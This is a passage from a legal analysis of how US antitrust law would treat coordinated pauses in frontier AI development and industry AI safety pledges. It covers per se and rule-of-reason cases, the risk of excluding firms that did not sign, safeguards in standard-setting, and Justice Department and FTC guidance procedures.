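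Developers could hardly deny that a coordinated pause is an agreement among competitors. Adding an auditor, or a supplier such as Nvidia, would not change that, because the competitors would still be limiting one another. The developers have better arguments about whether a pause restricts output and whether it is per se illegal.

### Is slower research a limit on output?

An agreement to hold back finished models is the easiest pause to classify under antitrust law. In the 1990s, the maker of the heart drug Cardizem CD agreed to pay another company $40 million a year to keep a cheaper copy off the market during their patent lawsuit. A federal appeals court held in 2003 that the agreement was illegal per se. In 2013, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to deals that settle such suits, largely because a valid patent may entitle its owner to keep copies off the market. AI developers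 have no comparable right to keep each other's models off the market.

It is harder to say whether a pause in training limits output, because the product does not exist yet and nobody knows how good it would have been. In a 2026 comment to the antitrust agencies, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University listed "the suppression of innovation" as a harm alongside restricted output, which suggests that the two are related but distinct. The smog case might have produced a ruling on agreements to delay new technology, but the carmakers settled. A plaintiff would argue that a company that stops training models will have no new ones to sell months later. A judge would probably find this persuasive for a model about to enter training, but much less so for early research that might never lead to a product.

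A limit on the computing power that developers use for training could raise a different antitrust problem, because it would also reduce their demand for chips and data centres. When durum wheat was scarce in the early 1960s, American macaroni makers agreed to use a blend that was only half durum. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that this was illegal price fixing, because the makers were trying to hold down the price of durum. If developers agreed to train smaller models, a data centre owner with unused capacity might sue before any subscriber did.

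O'Keefe (2021), however, argues in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* that an agreement never to build unsafe AI would not directly affect prices or output, because companies cannot charge more for a product they do not make. His argument is strongest for a kind of system that nobody sells and everyone intends to avoid permanently. It is weaker for a pause, because developers would keep selling their current models for longer and with less pressure to cut prices, which is what members of a cartel usually want.

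### Does the pause serve a joint project?

Developers could also argue that a pause is an ancillary restraint. Suppose five companies agree to warn one another when a model shows a dangerous new ability. A company that sends a warning has to stop and fix its model, while its rivals learn that the ability is within reach and can hurry to market first, so the company may prefer to keep quiet. If all five stop, it has less to lose by sending the warning. The pause might therefore support the warning system, much as the two retailers' promise in Polk Bros. helped to get their stores built.

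A plaintiff would answer that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without pausing anything, and that companies can send warnings anonymously or through a government agency. Felstead's earlier paper notes that the agencies' old guidelines applied the rule of reason to a restraint that was "reasonably necessary" to achieve the benefits of a genuine collaboration. A two-week hold on models with the same dangerous ability, while testers investigated it, might meet that standard. If developers instead stopped all frontier training for a year, the pause would not be ancillary to a collaboration, because it would be the whole project.

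The statute on joint research ventures would not help them either, because it excludes limits on output. Felstead proposes amending it to cover pauses that have narrow safety triggers, a time limit and a transparent process that outsiders can review.

### Is the market too new for the per se rule?

Felstead cites *Board of Regents* for the idea that courts may avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with an arrangement. But the Court said its decision there did not rest on inexperience. It used the rule of reason because sports teams have to agree on some restraints to have anything to sell. AI developers already sell models without agreeing on when to release them.

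The Court has also refused to exempt unfamiliar industries from the per se rule. In Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society (1982), doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that judges had little antitrust experience with health care. The Court applied the rule anyway, reasoning that it need not be justified again for each industry. Developers would have a stronger argument that their arrangement is new, because no court has ruled on a pause that begins when a model fails a safety test and ends when its developer fixes the problem. In 1979 the Court considered a licence that let broadcasters play millions of songs for one fee. The composers were literally fixing a price together, but the Court applied the rule of reason because the licence was a new product that none of them could have offered alone.

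A court would probably apply the per se rule to an agreement that nobody will release a stronger model before a fixed date. It might well apply the rule of reason to a short pause covering only models that have failed a particular test.

### Why safety did not save the engineers

If an agreement avoided the per se rule, developers could try to justify it, but courts may not accept safety, the justification they most want to give. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense of a ban on competitive bidding. The society's ban kept about 69,000 engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer.

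The trial court had made no findings on whether the ban made buildings safer, and the Supreme Court decided that none were needed. It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and that judges may not reopen the question for individual industries. It called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". O'Keefe points out that the defence closely resembles the usual argument for slowing AI, which is that rivals in a race will spend too little on safety.

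A general slowdown most closely resembles the engineers' ban on competitive bidding, since developers who agree to one are saying that competition itself is the danger. The engineers' ban did not address a specific hazard, and it applied equally to simple, low-risk projects. An agreement not to approve bridges that fail a load test would address a specific hazard. The Court did not condemn rules of that kind, and it said that ethical norms may "regulate and promote" competition. The society's present code tells members not to approve plans that fall short of engineering standards, and O'Keefe knew of no antitrust challenge to such safety rules.

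### What the later cases add

*Board of Regents* shows that defendants can persuade a court to apply the test they prefer and still lose the case. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) limited how many of its football games each university could show on television. The Supreme Court considered the association's reasons and struck down the limits, 7–2. The Court did not require an elaborate study of the market, because the universities had plainly agreed not to compete on price or output.

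In FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists (1986), dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Court rejected this defense under Professional Engineers because it assumed that informed customers would make bad choices. The FTC did not have to prove that dental care had become more expensive, since the dentists had withheld something their customers wanted. AI subscribers could likewise argue that developers who agree to hold back a model that is ready for release are withholding something their customers want.

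In NCAA v. Alston (2021), a case brought by students, the NCAA asked the Supreme Court for lenient antitrust treatment because it served educational as well as commercial aims. All nine justices refused, and said that defendants who want special treatment for important social goals should ask Congress. But the Court also said that firms do not have to use the least restrictive means available, and warned judges against redesigning a business arrangement to improve it slightly. Developers could cite that passage if a plaintiff argued that a 30-day pause should have lasted 25 days.

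If a court applies the rule of reason to a 90-day pause by all the leading developers, the subscriber first has to show harm to competition. According to the law review article *Against The Sliding Scale*, the influential antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda thought that plaintiffs must always prove either market power or actual harm. The subscriber could probably prove harm with internal release schedules showing that several companies withheld finished models.

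The developers must then identify a benefit to competition. Their stated motives alone may not convince a judge, and the FTC's chair has questioned the sincerity of companies that want permission to agree on development limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. If they establish a benefit, the subscriber can suggest less harmful ways to achieve it, such as publishing test results or letting each developer decide for itself when to wait.

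### Catastrophes and the people who bought nothing

Developers can reply that the earlier cases concerned ordinary risks, whereas a dangerous AI model could kill people who never bought it. Felstead suggests that a court might view a monitored pause triggered by tests more favorably, because the possible harm is catastrophic and most of the victims would be neither buyers nor sellers. This is a good economic argument, because customers have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers, so competition for customers will not produce enough protection.

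The argument distinguishes the dentists' case, where the patients and insurers bore most of the risk themselves. It is weaker against Professional Engineers, because a falling bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The Court considered dangerous products in general and said that exceptions for them would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". O'Keefe accepts that the benefits of a restraint must reach consumers, and that protecting the wider public does not count. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts also argued that the agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that doing so would open antitrust cases to many other social goals.

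One appeals court has gone further than the Supreme Court. In Wilk v. American Medical Association (1983), chiropractors sued over an ethical rule that discouraged doctors from working with them. The Seventh Circuit declined to apply the per se rule. It said the association could defend itself by proving that its main motive was a genuine and reasonable concern for scientific patient care, and that no less restrictive measure would have met that concern. O'Keefe considers medical rules like this one the best hope for an agreement against unsafe AI. But the association failed to prove its defence at the next trial, and the same court upheld an injunction against it in 1990. The defence also concerned care for the doctors' own patients, so even that court might not extend it to protecting strangers.

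A better argument is that the market cannot work unless buyers can trust the products. In California Dental Association v. FTC (1999), the Supreme Court required a full analysis of an association's limits on how dentists advertised discounts, because patients find it hard to judge dental services and the limits might have protected them from misleading claims. Similarly, a hospital buying AI cannot easily tell whether a model's safeguards work. If every model on sale had passed a credible test, cautious customers might buy more. An accident at one company could also drive customers away from the others, or cause governments to shut down the whole market.

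The developers would still have to explain why they need to keep a model off the market rather than just label it. Their most useful authority is probably *Allied Tube*, the plastic conduit case, in which the Court acknowledged that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make some products. It nevertheless said that safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on "objective expert judgments" and the procedures keep out people with an interest in blocking competitors. A rule against selling any model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen might qualify if independent scientists wrote it, but a rule against selling any model before June would not.

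O'Keefe would go further and put the rule in the ethical code of a professional body for AI engineers. He claims this gives the engineers a plausible route to review under the rule of reason, but does not predict that they would win. But companies, not individual engineers, decide when to release a model, so a judge may suspect that the employers are using the profession as cover.

### Alaga and Schuett's four versions

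The most detailed proposal for a coordinated pause is a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and doesn't publish related research. Other developers receive a notice and do the same with their own similar models. Work resumes once the danger has been investigated, precautions are in place, and the models have been shown to meet set safety thresholds.

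Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a coordinated pause, and Felstead's earlier paper assesses the antitrust risk of each. The assessment in the last column of the table differs somewhat from Felstead's.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Felstead's assessment | Likely exposure under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little concern | Low at first, rising if developers keep answering one another's notices |
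| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | Considerable risk of per se treatment | Very high |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor | Risky, but with an argument for the rule of reason | High, or moderate if each developer pauses only its own failed models |
| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | No violation | None for obeying, but private additions remain exposed |

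Felstead is right that a truly voluntary pause involves no agreement, but the scheme's notices to competitors make it less safe than that suggests. If one developer's notice leads the other four to stop within a day, and this happens three times, a plaintiff could argue that they have an understanding, whatever they call it. Each developer would need a record of its own reasons for stopping, and would be safer if it sometimes decided not to stop.

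An agreement to pause carries the most antitrust risk because the developers promise one another to stop supplying products, and a plaintiff can read the terms in the contract.

Under the mutual auditor version, each developer signs only with the auditor. Felstead thinks the auditor's independence and objective tests could support an argument for the rule of reason, by analogy with industries such as sports, where rivals must coordinate to have a product at all. The separate contracts add little protection from antitrust liability. A developer that agrees to stop when a competitor's model fails is relying on that competitor to do the same, so the auditor would probably be the hub of an agreement among the developers. The analogy with sports is also weak, because the Court in Board of Regents relied on that need to coordinate, and AI developers can offer models without it.

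Alaga and Schuett's scheme would be much easier to defend if it didn't require companies to stop when another company's model fails. An auditor that can block only the model that failed is doing something close to product certification. This change would sacrifice some safety, since a competitor may be weeks away from building the same dangerous ability, but the auditor could warn that competitor and test its model next.

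Felstead calls a pause required by statute the cleanest solution, since merely obeying a law is not an agreement. But the law would have to set the terms of the pause itself. In 1987 the Supreme Court refused to shield from antitrust law a New York system that made liquor shops add a fixed markup to prices that wholesalers chose, because the state did not supervise those prices. A law that ordered developers to pause for as long as they jointly thought necessary could fail to protect them for the same reason.

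*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government could authorise developers to coordinate on safety. State-action immunity requires active supervision, so officials would need the expertise to review why a pause started and the power to end it.

### The features that make a pause work

An informal appeal is unlikely to stop AI developers from racing each other. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be sure the others would pause too.

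In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a credible pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Felstead observes that the features that make a pause effective would also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

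| Feature | Why the pause needs it | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nobody wants to stop alone | It proves the agreement |
| Notice of failed tests | Rivals have to know when to stop | It shows how they coordinated |
| Verification | A secret training run could win the race | It shows they were monitoring one another |
| Penalties | Leaving early could be very profitable | They show that no firm was free to compete |

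Economists look for the same features in cartels, whose members can profit by secretly selling more while the others hold back. Developers can weaken one part of this evidence by having inspectors report to a government or the public rather than to competitors. Anthropic has already let outside evaluators work inside the company, a step that *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes as voluntary and unilateral. But outside inspection cannot replace the commitment to stop, and without that commitment a pause again depends on public pressure.

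### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

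Even the subscribers in Buist accept that a company may delay its own model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic gave up that much time without any public promise that its competitors would do the same, which makes the delay look like a real choice by one firm.

Gangwar reported that Anthropic wants other companies to follow. If OpenAI announced a six-week delay of its own in January, that would be parallel conduct, and a plaintiff would look for evidence that the two companies had discussed it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI has so far responded publicly by echoing the call for guardrails. Amodei's essay also proposes a law that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but he considers a complete pause in AI development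 "both infeasible and undesirable".

The delay could make a later coordinated pause harder to defend. A plaintiff could cite it as proof that a leading developer can slow down alone, which harms competition less than a coordinated pause would. The developers would answer that a six-week delay at one company does not protect anyone from a careless competitor. The Anthropic Institute made that point earlier in the year, writing that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without solving the wider problem.

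### The Seoul clause with a shared threshold

In the Seoul commitments, each company already promises not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its own threshold. A hypothetical example shows how changing that clause would affect the antitrust risk. Three developers use the same test, which measures how many steps a novice can complete, with a model's help, in making a known pathogen. Each developer has a finished model but no adequate safeguard.

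| Developer | Own limit | Model's score | Result under its own limit | Result under a shared limit of 40% | Result if one failure stops everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 45% | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| B | 50% | 45% | Released | Withheld | Withheld |
| C | 60% | 35% | Released | Released | Withheld |

When the developers set their own limits, customers lose only A's model, and A alone decided to withhold it. Because all three developers accepted the Seoul text, a plaintiff could show that they agreed to have limits. She would struggle to show that this agreement harmed anyone, since each developer chose its own limit and can change it by explaining why. Using the same test makes the models easier to compare but does not determine which ones go on sale.

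The shared limit keeps B's model off the market too. B's subscribers can now claim an antitrust injury, because they would have had the model without the agreement. A's subscribers still cannot, because A would have withheld its model anyway. The developers would defend the limit as a product standard, and their chances would depend heavily on who chose 40 percent and why. If independent biologists set it after publishing their reasons, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the developers would have a respectable case that buyers benefit from knowing what every model on the market has passed. If three executives chose it because it would hold B back until A caught up, the limit would be close to a naked restraint.

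Under the shared trigger, A's failure obliges C to withhold a model that passed the test, so the developers can no longer defend doing so as keeping a dangerous product off the market. They could still argue that C's model may have a hidden version of the same ability, or that A would not have reported its result if C could use the delay to take A's customers. A judge would probably see C's promise as a limit on output and might well apply the per se rule. The developers could reduce that risk by requiring C only to retest its model for the same weakness when A's fails. C could then release the model as soon as it passed.

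## Firms that did not sign

An agreement to hold back models hurts the developers' own customers. A government-convened pledge could also hurt developers that did not sign it, if it caused them to lose suppliers or buyers. Such a developer might have an easier case than the subscriber, because it could point to particular contracts it had lost.

Whether excluding a developer that did not sign is legal depends largely on who excluded it and whether they agreed to do so. A group boycott is an agreement among firms not to deal with a rival, supplier or customer, and courts treat some group boycotts as illegal per se. Courts are far more tolerant when a firm decides by itself whom to deal with.

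### Burners, boilers and office supplies

Radiant Burners, a small company in Lombard, Illinois, made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners' complaint (1957) quoted an association pamphlet that described the program as a plan to give consumers safe appliances through voluntary national standards. The company submitted its burner twice and never got the seal, although it said the burner was safer and more efficient than some that had passed. It alleged that competing manufacturers in the association influenced the tests. Gas utilities, each a legal monopoly in its own area, also belonged to the association, and they refused to supply gas for burners without the seal.

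In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court reinstated a case that the lower courts had dismissed because they saw no harm to the public at large. Customers would not buy even a good burner if they could not get gas for it, and the Court would not tolerate a boycott merely because the victim was too small to matter to the economy. The Court assumed the allegations were true and did not find that anyone had rigged the tests.

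A standard can also do damage when nobody enforces it. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the American market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A newcomer, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers. A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which 46 states had adopted. He and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a letter to ask the society whether a device with a time delay met the code. The chairman then wrote the society's reply, suggesting that time delays were dangerous, and an employee of the society signed it without checking it. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen repeated the claim to customers. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit,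 for salvage value.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even if they had not meant to benefit it. The Court reasoned that only the society could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse, and that the threat of damages would encourage it to do so. Three dissenting justices objected that the society answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about this one code, and that a single fraudulent answer had exposed it to crippling damages. The society later settled for $4.75 million.

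The Accord's signatories could face similar trouble if their regular meetings began to produce opinions on other companies' safeguards. Suppose a start-up invents a cheaper way to monitor its models, and a hospital asks whether the method meets the signatories' standards. If an engineer at a competing developer replies in a single unofficial email that it does not, the start-up could lose customers across the industry.

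The third case limited the per se rule. About 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest belonged to a wholesale cooperative. In 1978 they expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without notice, an explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same prices but lost its share of the profits, which had come to about $10,000 that year. The Ninth Circuit held that the expulsion was illegal per se because the cooperative had offered no fair procedure.

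In Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It said that the boycotts it had condemned per se generally had most of these features:

1. The boycott cut off a supply, facility or market that the victim needed in order to compete.
2. The firms behind it had a dominant position in the market.
3. They had no plausible argument that it made the market more efficient or competitive.

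A boycott need not have all three traits to be illegal per se. But Pacific had to show at the outset that the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed, and it had not tried to. Without that showing, the rule of reason applies. The Court added in a footnote that dealing with a competitor on worse terms might also be illegal per se if it put the competitor at a severe disadvantage.

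### Four routes to exclusion

A pledge could shut out a developer in four main ways, and the legal result depends on who made the decision.

| Route | Usual source of the harm | Likely result under antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories refuse to deal with outsiders | Private agreement | A group boycott, possibly illegal per se |
| A chip or cloud supplier requires a signature | The supplier's own choice | Usually lawful, unless developers arranged it |
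| Customers or insurers expect a signature | Many independent choices | Lawful, unless they acted together or signatories misused the standard |
| Government buys only from signatories, or makes the pledge law | Government action | No claim against the government, and immunity for lobbying |

The Accord's reported terms do not call for the signatories to avoid doing business with anyone. If they agreed to sell access to their models only to developers that had signed, they would be taking the greatest risk of the four. Many start-ups build products on the signatories' models, and losing access to all of them at once could ruin a start-up. The signatories would answer that a start-up can still buy from Microsoft or Mistral, or download a model for free. They would have more trouble showing how it helps competition to refuse an ordinary sale to a company just because it had not signed.

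A milder way to exclude firms that did not sign would be to share security warnings only among signatories. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down rules that let newspapers in the Associated Press keep its news from their local competitors. Developers could justify sending sensitive warnings only to companies that can keep them secret, but that justifies requiring good security, which a company can have without signing the commitments.

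A developer acting alone has much more freedom. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding start-up. Courts judge a refusal like this under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation. *Refusals to Deal* (2010) explains that the court never considers whether the refusal was lawful if the company has no monopoly power and no dangerous likelihood of gaining it. Anthropic had strong competitors, so Windsurf would probably have lost on that point.

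Nvidia is the supplier whose refusal to sell would hurt most, because it dominates the market for AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support for the Accord before the signing, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). If Nvidia decided by itself to sell only to signatories, Section 1 would not apply. Nvidia may have the monopoly power that Section 2 requires, but even a monopolist may choose its customers, with narrow exceptions. A judge would still wonder why Nvidia was turning away sales, and might suspect that it was doing the other signatories a favour.

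If Nvidia had made a deal with just one developer, the rule of reason would apply, because the Supreme Court held in 1998 that a boycott is illegal per se only if it involves an agreement among competitors. A supplier that joins a boycott organised by its customers is in a worse position. In a Texas case that the law firm Lewis Brisbois described, two steel distributors set out to stop manufacturers from supplying a new competitor. A jury found that two manufacturers, JSW and Nucor, had joined in, and awarded $52 million, which was trebled to $156 million. In 2015 an appeals court upheld the verdict against JSW but cleared Nucor, whose refusal to supply the competitor fitted its own practice of favouring existing customers. A chip or cloud supplier that intends to refuse unsigned developers should therefore be able to prove that it made the decision independently.

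Neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed the Accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended the White House lunch, Stan reported. Cloud providers therefore seem unlikely to require customers to make a promise that these two companies have not made themselves.

Customers may also require AI firms to have signed the commitments. A hospital might buy AI only from signatories, much as it prefers equipment with a safety mark. If thousands of hospitals each decided this separately, a firm that had not signed could lose a lot of business without anyone violating antitrust law. But hospitals that agreed with each other to impose the condition would have to defend that agreement.

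Insurers have a stronger reason to ask for audits, because they pay for losses. A 1945 statute exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but it does not exempt boycotts. In Hartford Fire (1993), the Supreme Court distinguished insurers that agree on the terms of a policy from those that withhold unrelated business to obtain the terms they want. Insurers that jointly required an audit for AI coverage might therefore keep their exemption. They would probably lose it if they also refused to insure an unaudited developer's offices against fire.

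When the government decides to buy only from signatories, a firm that did not sign has no antitrust claim against it, and petitioning immunity protects companies that lobbied for the condition. The firm would have to use procurement law, which allows federal agencies to restrict competition for a contract only as far as their needs or another law requires. The government already sets its own terms for some AI suppliers. In June 2026, President Trump ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company could, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that troops depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The directive also offered partnerships to "willing private-sector companies". It came three months before the Accord, so it did not make signing a condition.

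If Congress wrote the Accord into law, firms that did not sign would have an antitrust claim only for business they lost through the signatories' private conduct, as in *Allied Tube*.

### Do safety pledges raise rivals' costs?

Critics of the large developers argue that a company can gain from an expensive rule if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The alleged wage agreement in Pennington is a classic example. Large, mechanised mines needed fewer workers for each ton of coal, so a high wage hurt them less than it hurt small mines.

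The Accord's controls and audits could have a similar effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that they cost every developer $6 million a year. A company with 10 million paying subscribers would spend 60 cents a year on each. A start-up with 20,000 subscribers would spend $300 on each, which is more than the $240 a year it collects from a subscriber paying $20 a month. A small company's audit would probably cost less, but the company would still need specialist staff and independent directors.

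Chen (2026) argues in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that a company with thousands of engineers can absorb such costs but one with 40 people cannot. Chen finds nothing in the Accord that adjusts the requirements to a company's size. Karpf (2026) criticises Amodei's earlier essay on similar grounds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere, but says Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf, who does not want fewer rules, thinks monitoring fails unless the government enforces it, and that the industry should not shape the rules it has to follow.

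A voluntary pledge costs nothing to a company that does not sign it, which is an obvious weakness in the argument. While the six signatories pay for auditors, an outsider can spend the same money on better models or lower prices. The Accord can raise outsiders' costs only if something makes it hard to do business without complying. Chen thinks the most important clause for small companies is the one suggesting that the commitments might become law. Antitrust law offers small companies the least help against that clause.

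Defenders of the Accord can also reply that a pledge excludes no one if any company may join, the criteria are public and the signatories remain free to deal with outsiders. Zuckerberg, who reportedly drafted the text, called it "an accord that the whole industry could come to". This is a good defense of the present text, which is public and does not require signatories to shun anyone. But the signatories have not published a procedure for joining, and they will write the more detailed standards at their own meetings. A start-up that does not object to audits in principle could still suffer if six larger competitors decide what an adequate audit includes.

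### Which outsiders are most exposed?

Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, may find some of the promises hard to keep. The Accord requires companies to monitor their models during deployment, but a developer cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computer. Meta and Nvidia have both published weights and still signed, so the signatories evidently do not think the promise bans publishing them. If the signatories later adopted a standard that no open-weight model could meet, they would need evidence that open models were more dangerous, since at least some signatories would gain customers from the change.

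Start-ups are vulnerable because they depend on a few suppliers and have little money for a long lawsuit. Some government-convened pledges have included them. Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Hugging Face, which distributes open models, signed the Paris Call.

Foreign developers may find it harder to join the Accord, since all six signatories are American. President Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). A foreign company that lost American customers to a boycott could sue in the United States like anyone else. If it lost customers only in Germany, American antitrust law would probably not apply, because a 1982 statute generally requires a direct and substantial effect on American commerce.

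No AI developer is publicly known to have lost chips, cloud services, investment or customers because it did not sign a government-convened pledge. Mistral raised €385 million in December 2023 without having accepted the White House commitments. DeepSeek has signed none of the four main pledges, but its app topped Apple's American download chart in January 2025. DeepSeek has had trouble getting Nvidia's best chips because of American export controls, which apply to Chinese companies whether or not they have signed a pledge.

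This evidence is limited because the Accord is only about ten weeks old. Suppliers and investors also rarely have to explain why they turn a company down, so a developer could lose business for not signing and never find out. For now, exclusion is a risk that depends on what the signatories do next, and a non-signer that sued today would struggle to identify any loss.

### Safeguards in standard-setting

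American law both encourages standard-setting and polices it. *Laws, Cases and Regulations*, a guide to the subject, explains that without such policing, participants can use the process for their own commercial advantage at others' expense. The signatories can reduce that danger mainly through how they write and apply their standards.

A first step could be to publish criteria that refer to a specific risk and the evidence for it. Radiant Burners built much of its complaint on the claim that the gas association had no objective tests. The criteria should also state the result a safeguard has to achieve, so that a start-up can meet them with a cheaper method than the one Google or OpenAI uses. Outsiders need a chance to comment on drafts and a way to join at a reasonable cost.

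People who work for a competitor should not decide whether an outsider's product complies. In Hydrolevel, the boiler society let the chairman answer a question he had helped to write, and nobody independent checked his reply. An outside expert could review each decision before it goes out, and the signatories could publish the decisions so that mistakes come to light. The Court left open how it would treat a good-faith interpretation "reasonably supported by health or safety considerations", so a record of the technical reasons could be useful in a later case.

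A company that fails an assessment should receive notice, reasons and an appeal. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer and refused to tell him why. Congress had given the exchange power to regulate its members, but the Supreme Court held that this power did not protect it when it acted so unfairly. The Accord's signatories have no such power from Congress, and the Court said in Northwest that fair procedure cannot save a boycott that is illegal per se. A hearing would therefore not protect the six companies if they agreed to cut off every developer that failed their test. They would be much safer publishing the result and letting each company and customer decide for itself how to respond.

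## What an agency letter or guideline can and cannot do

The signatories could ask a federal agency about such safeguards before adopting them. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge the proposed conduct. The FTC or its staff can respond with an advisory opinion. Neither document would stop a state attorney general or a subscriber from suing.

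### The two procedures

According to the US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, the department has no authority to give private parties advisory opinions, so it states only its own enforcement intentions. The FTC does give advice under its own rules.

| | Business review letter | FTC advisory opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Firms planning the conduct | Any person or company |
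| What they must disclose | All relevant data, documents and side understandings, including oral ones | All material facts, including the names of the companies |
| What they cannot ask about | Conduct already under way | Hypothetical questions, or conduct that an agency is already investigating |
| Time | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline |
| Publication | Request and letter at once, supporting material within 30 days | Request and advice, once the firm has received it |
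| What the answer promises | The department's intention on the date of the letter | From the commissioners, no action over good-faith reliance; from staff, no such promise |
| Withdrawal | At any time | At any time, with notice to the firm |

Several of these rules would matter to companies that signed a pledge in front of a president. Firms may rely only on a written letter signed by the head of the antitrust division or a delegate, so they could not rely on anything officials said at the signing of the Accord. The department also reviews only proposed conduct, so the companies could ask about a standard they had not yet adopted but not about meetings they had already held. A letter covers only the firms that joined the request. If OpenAI and Google obtained one, Meta could not rely on it, even for identical conduct.

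The department has a faster track for joint ventures and information exchanges, the two kinds of plan that AI developers would be most likely to propose. It aims to answer in 60 to 90 days if firms submit a long list of documents with their request, according to the US Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* The list includes any document about whether the plan is legal, which could cover the firms' own legal advice unless they withheld it as privileged. In practice, the department generally took three to six months, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026), and staff shortages may now make it slower.

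An opinion from the FTC's commissioners protects firms more than a business review letter does. The commissioners can revoke the opinion, but they will not proceed against a firm for what it did in good faith before then, as long as it disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly when told to. They answer only questions that are novel or of significant public interest, and AI safety cooperation would probably meet both criteria. But most of the FTC's antitrust opinions have come from its staff, usually about health care. Staff opinions don't include the same promise, so the commissioners can rescind one and sue.

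The Justice Department's rule offers some reassurance about criminal charges to an executive deciding whether to attend a standards meeting. A sentence in the rule, dating from 1977, records that the department had never prosecuted a firm after stating that it did not intend to sue, if the firm had made full and true disclosure. This describes past practice and does not commit the department to anything.

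### How long the comfort lasts

The department issued more than 150 business review letters between 1991 and 2021, but the programme was then inactive for five years. On 8 July 2026 Dina Kallay, a deputy head of the antitrust division, announced its return and gave companies an "open invitation" to ask for guidance.

Four weeks later, the department withdrew its 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote at company meetings. The law firm A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026) reports that the withdrawal may signal future antitrust scrutiny of the adviser and its industry. A letter can last for decades, as this one did for 39 years, but firms can't count on new officials to read it the same way.

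In 2015 the Justice Department told the IEEE, an engineering association that writes the standards for Wi-Fi, that it did not intend to challenge the association's new patent policy. In 2020, under a different administration, the department wrote again to say that people had misinterpreted the first letter and that parts of it were out of date. AI safety has become at least as political as patent policy, so the department could also revise a letter about it after an election.

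### Letters about security and emergencies

The department has cleared cooperation on security before. In October 2000 it answered the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted energy companies to exchange warnings and good practice on computer security. The companies would not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation, and the department said these limits should be enough to protect competition. In October 2014 it gave a similar answer to CyberPoint, a company that planned to run a platform called TruSTAR, on which members could report cyberattacks anonymously and work together on fixes.

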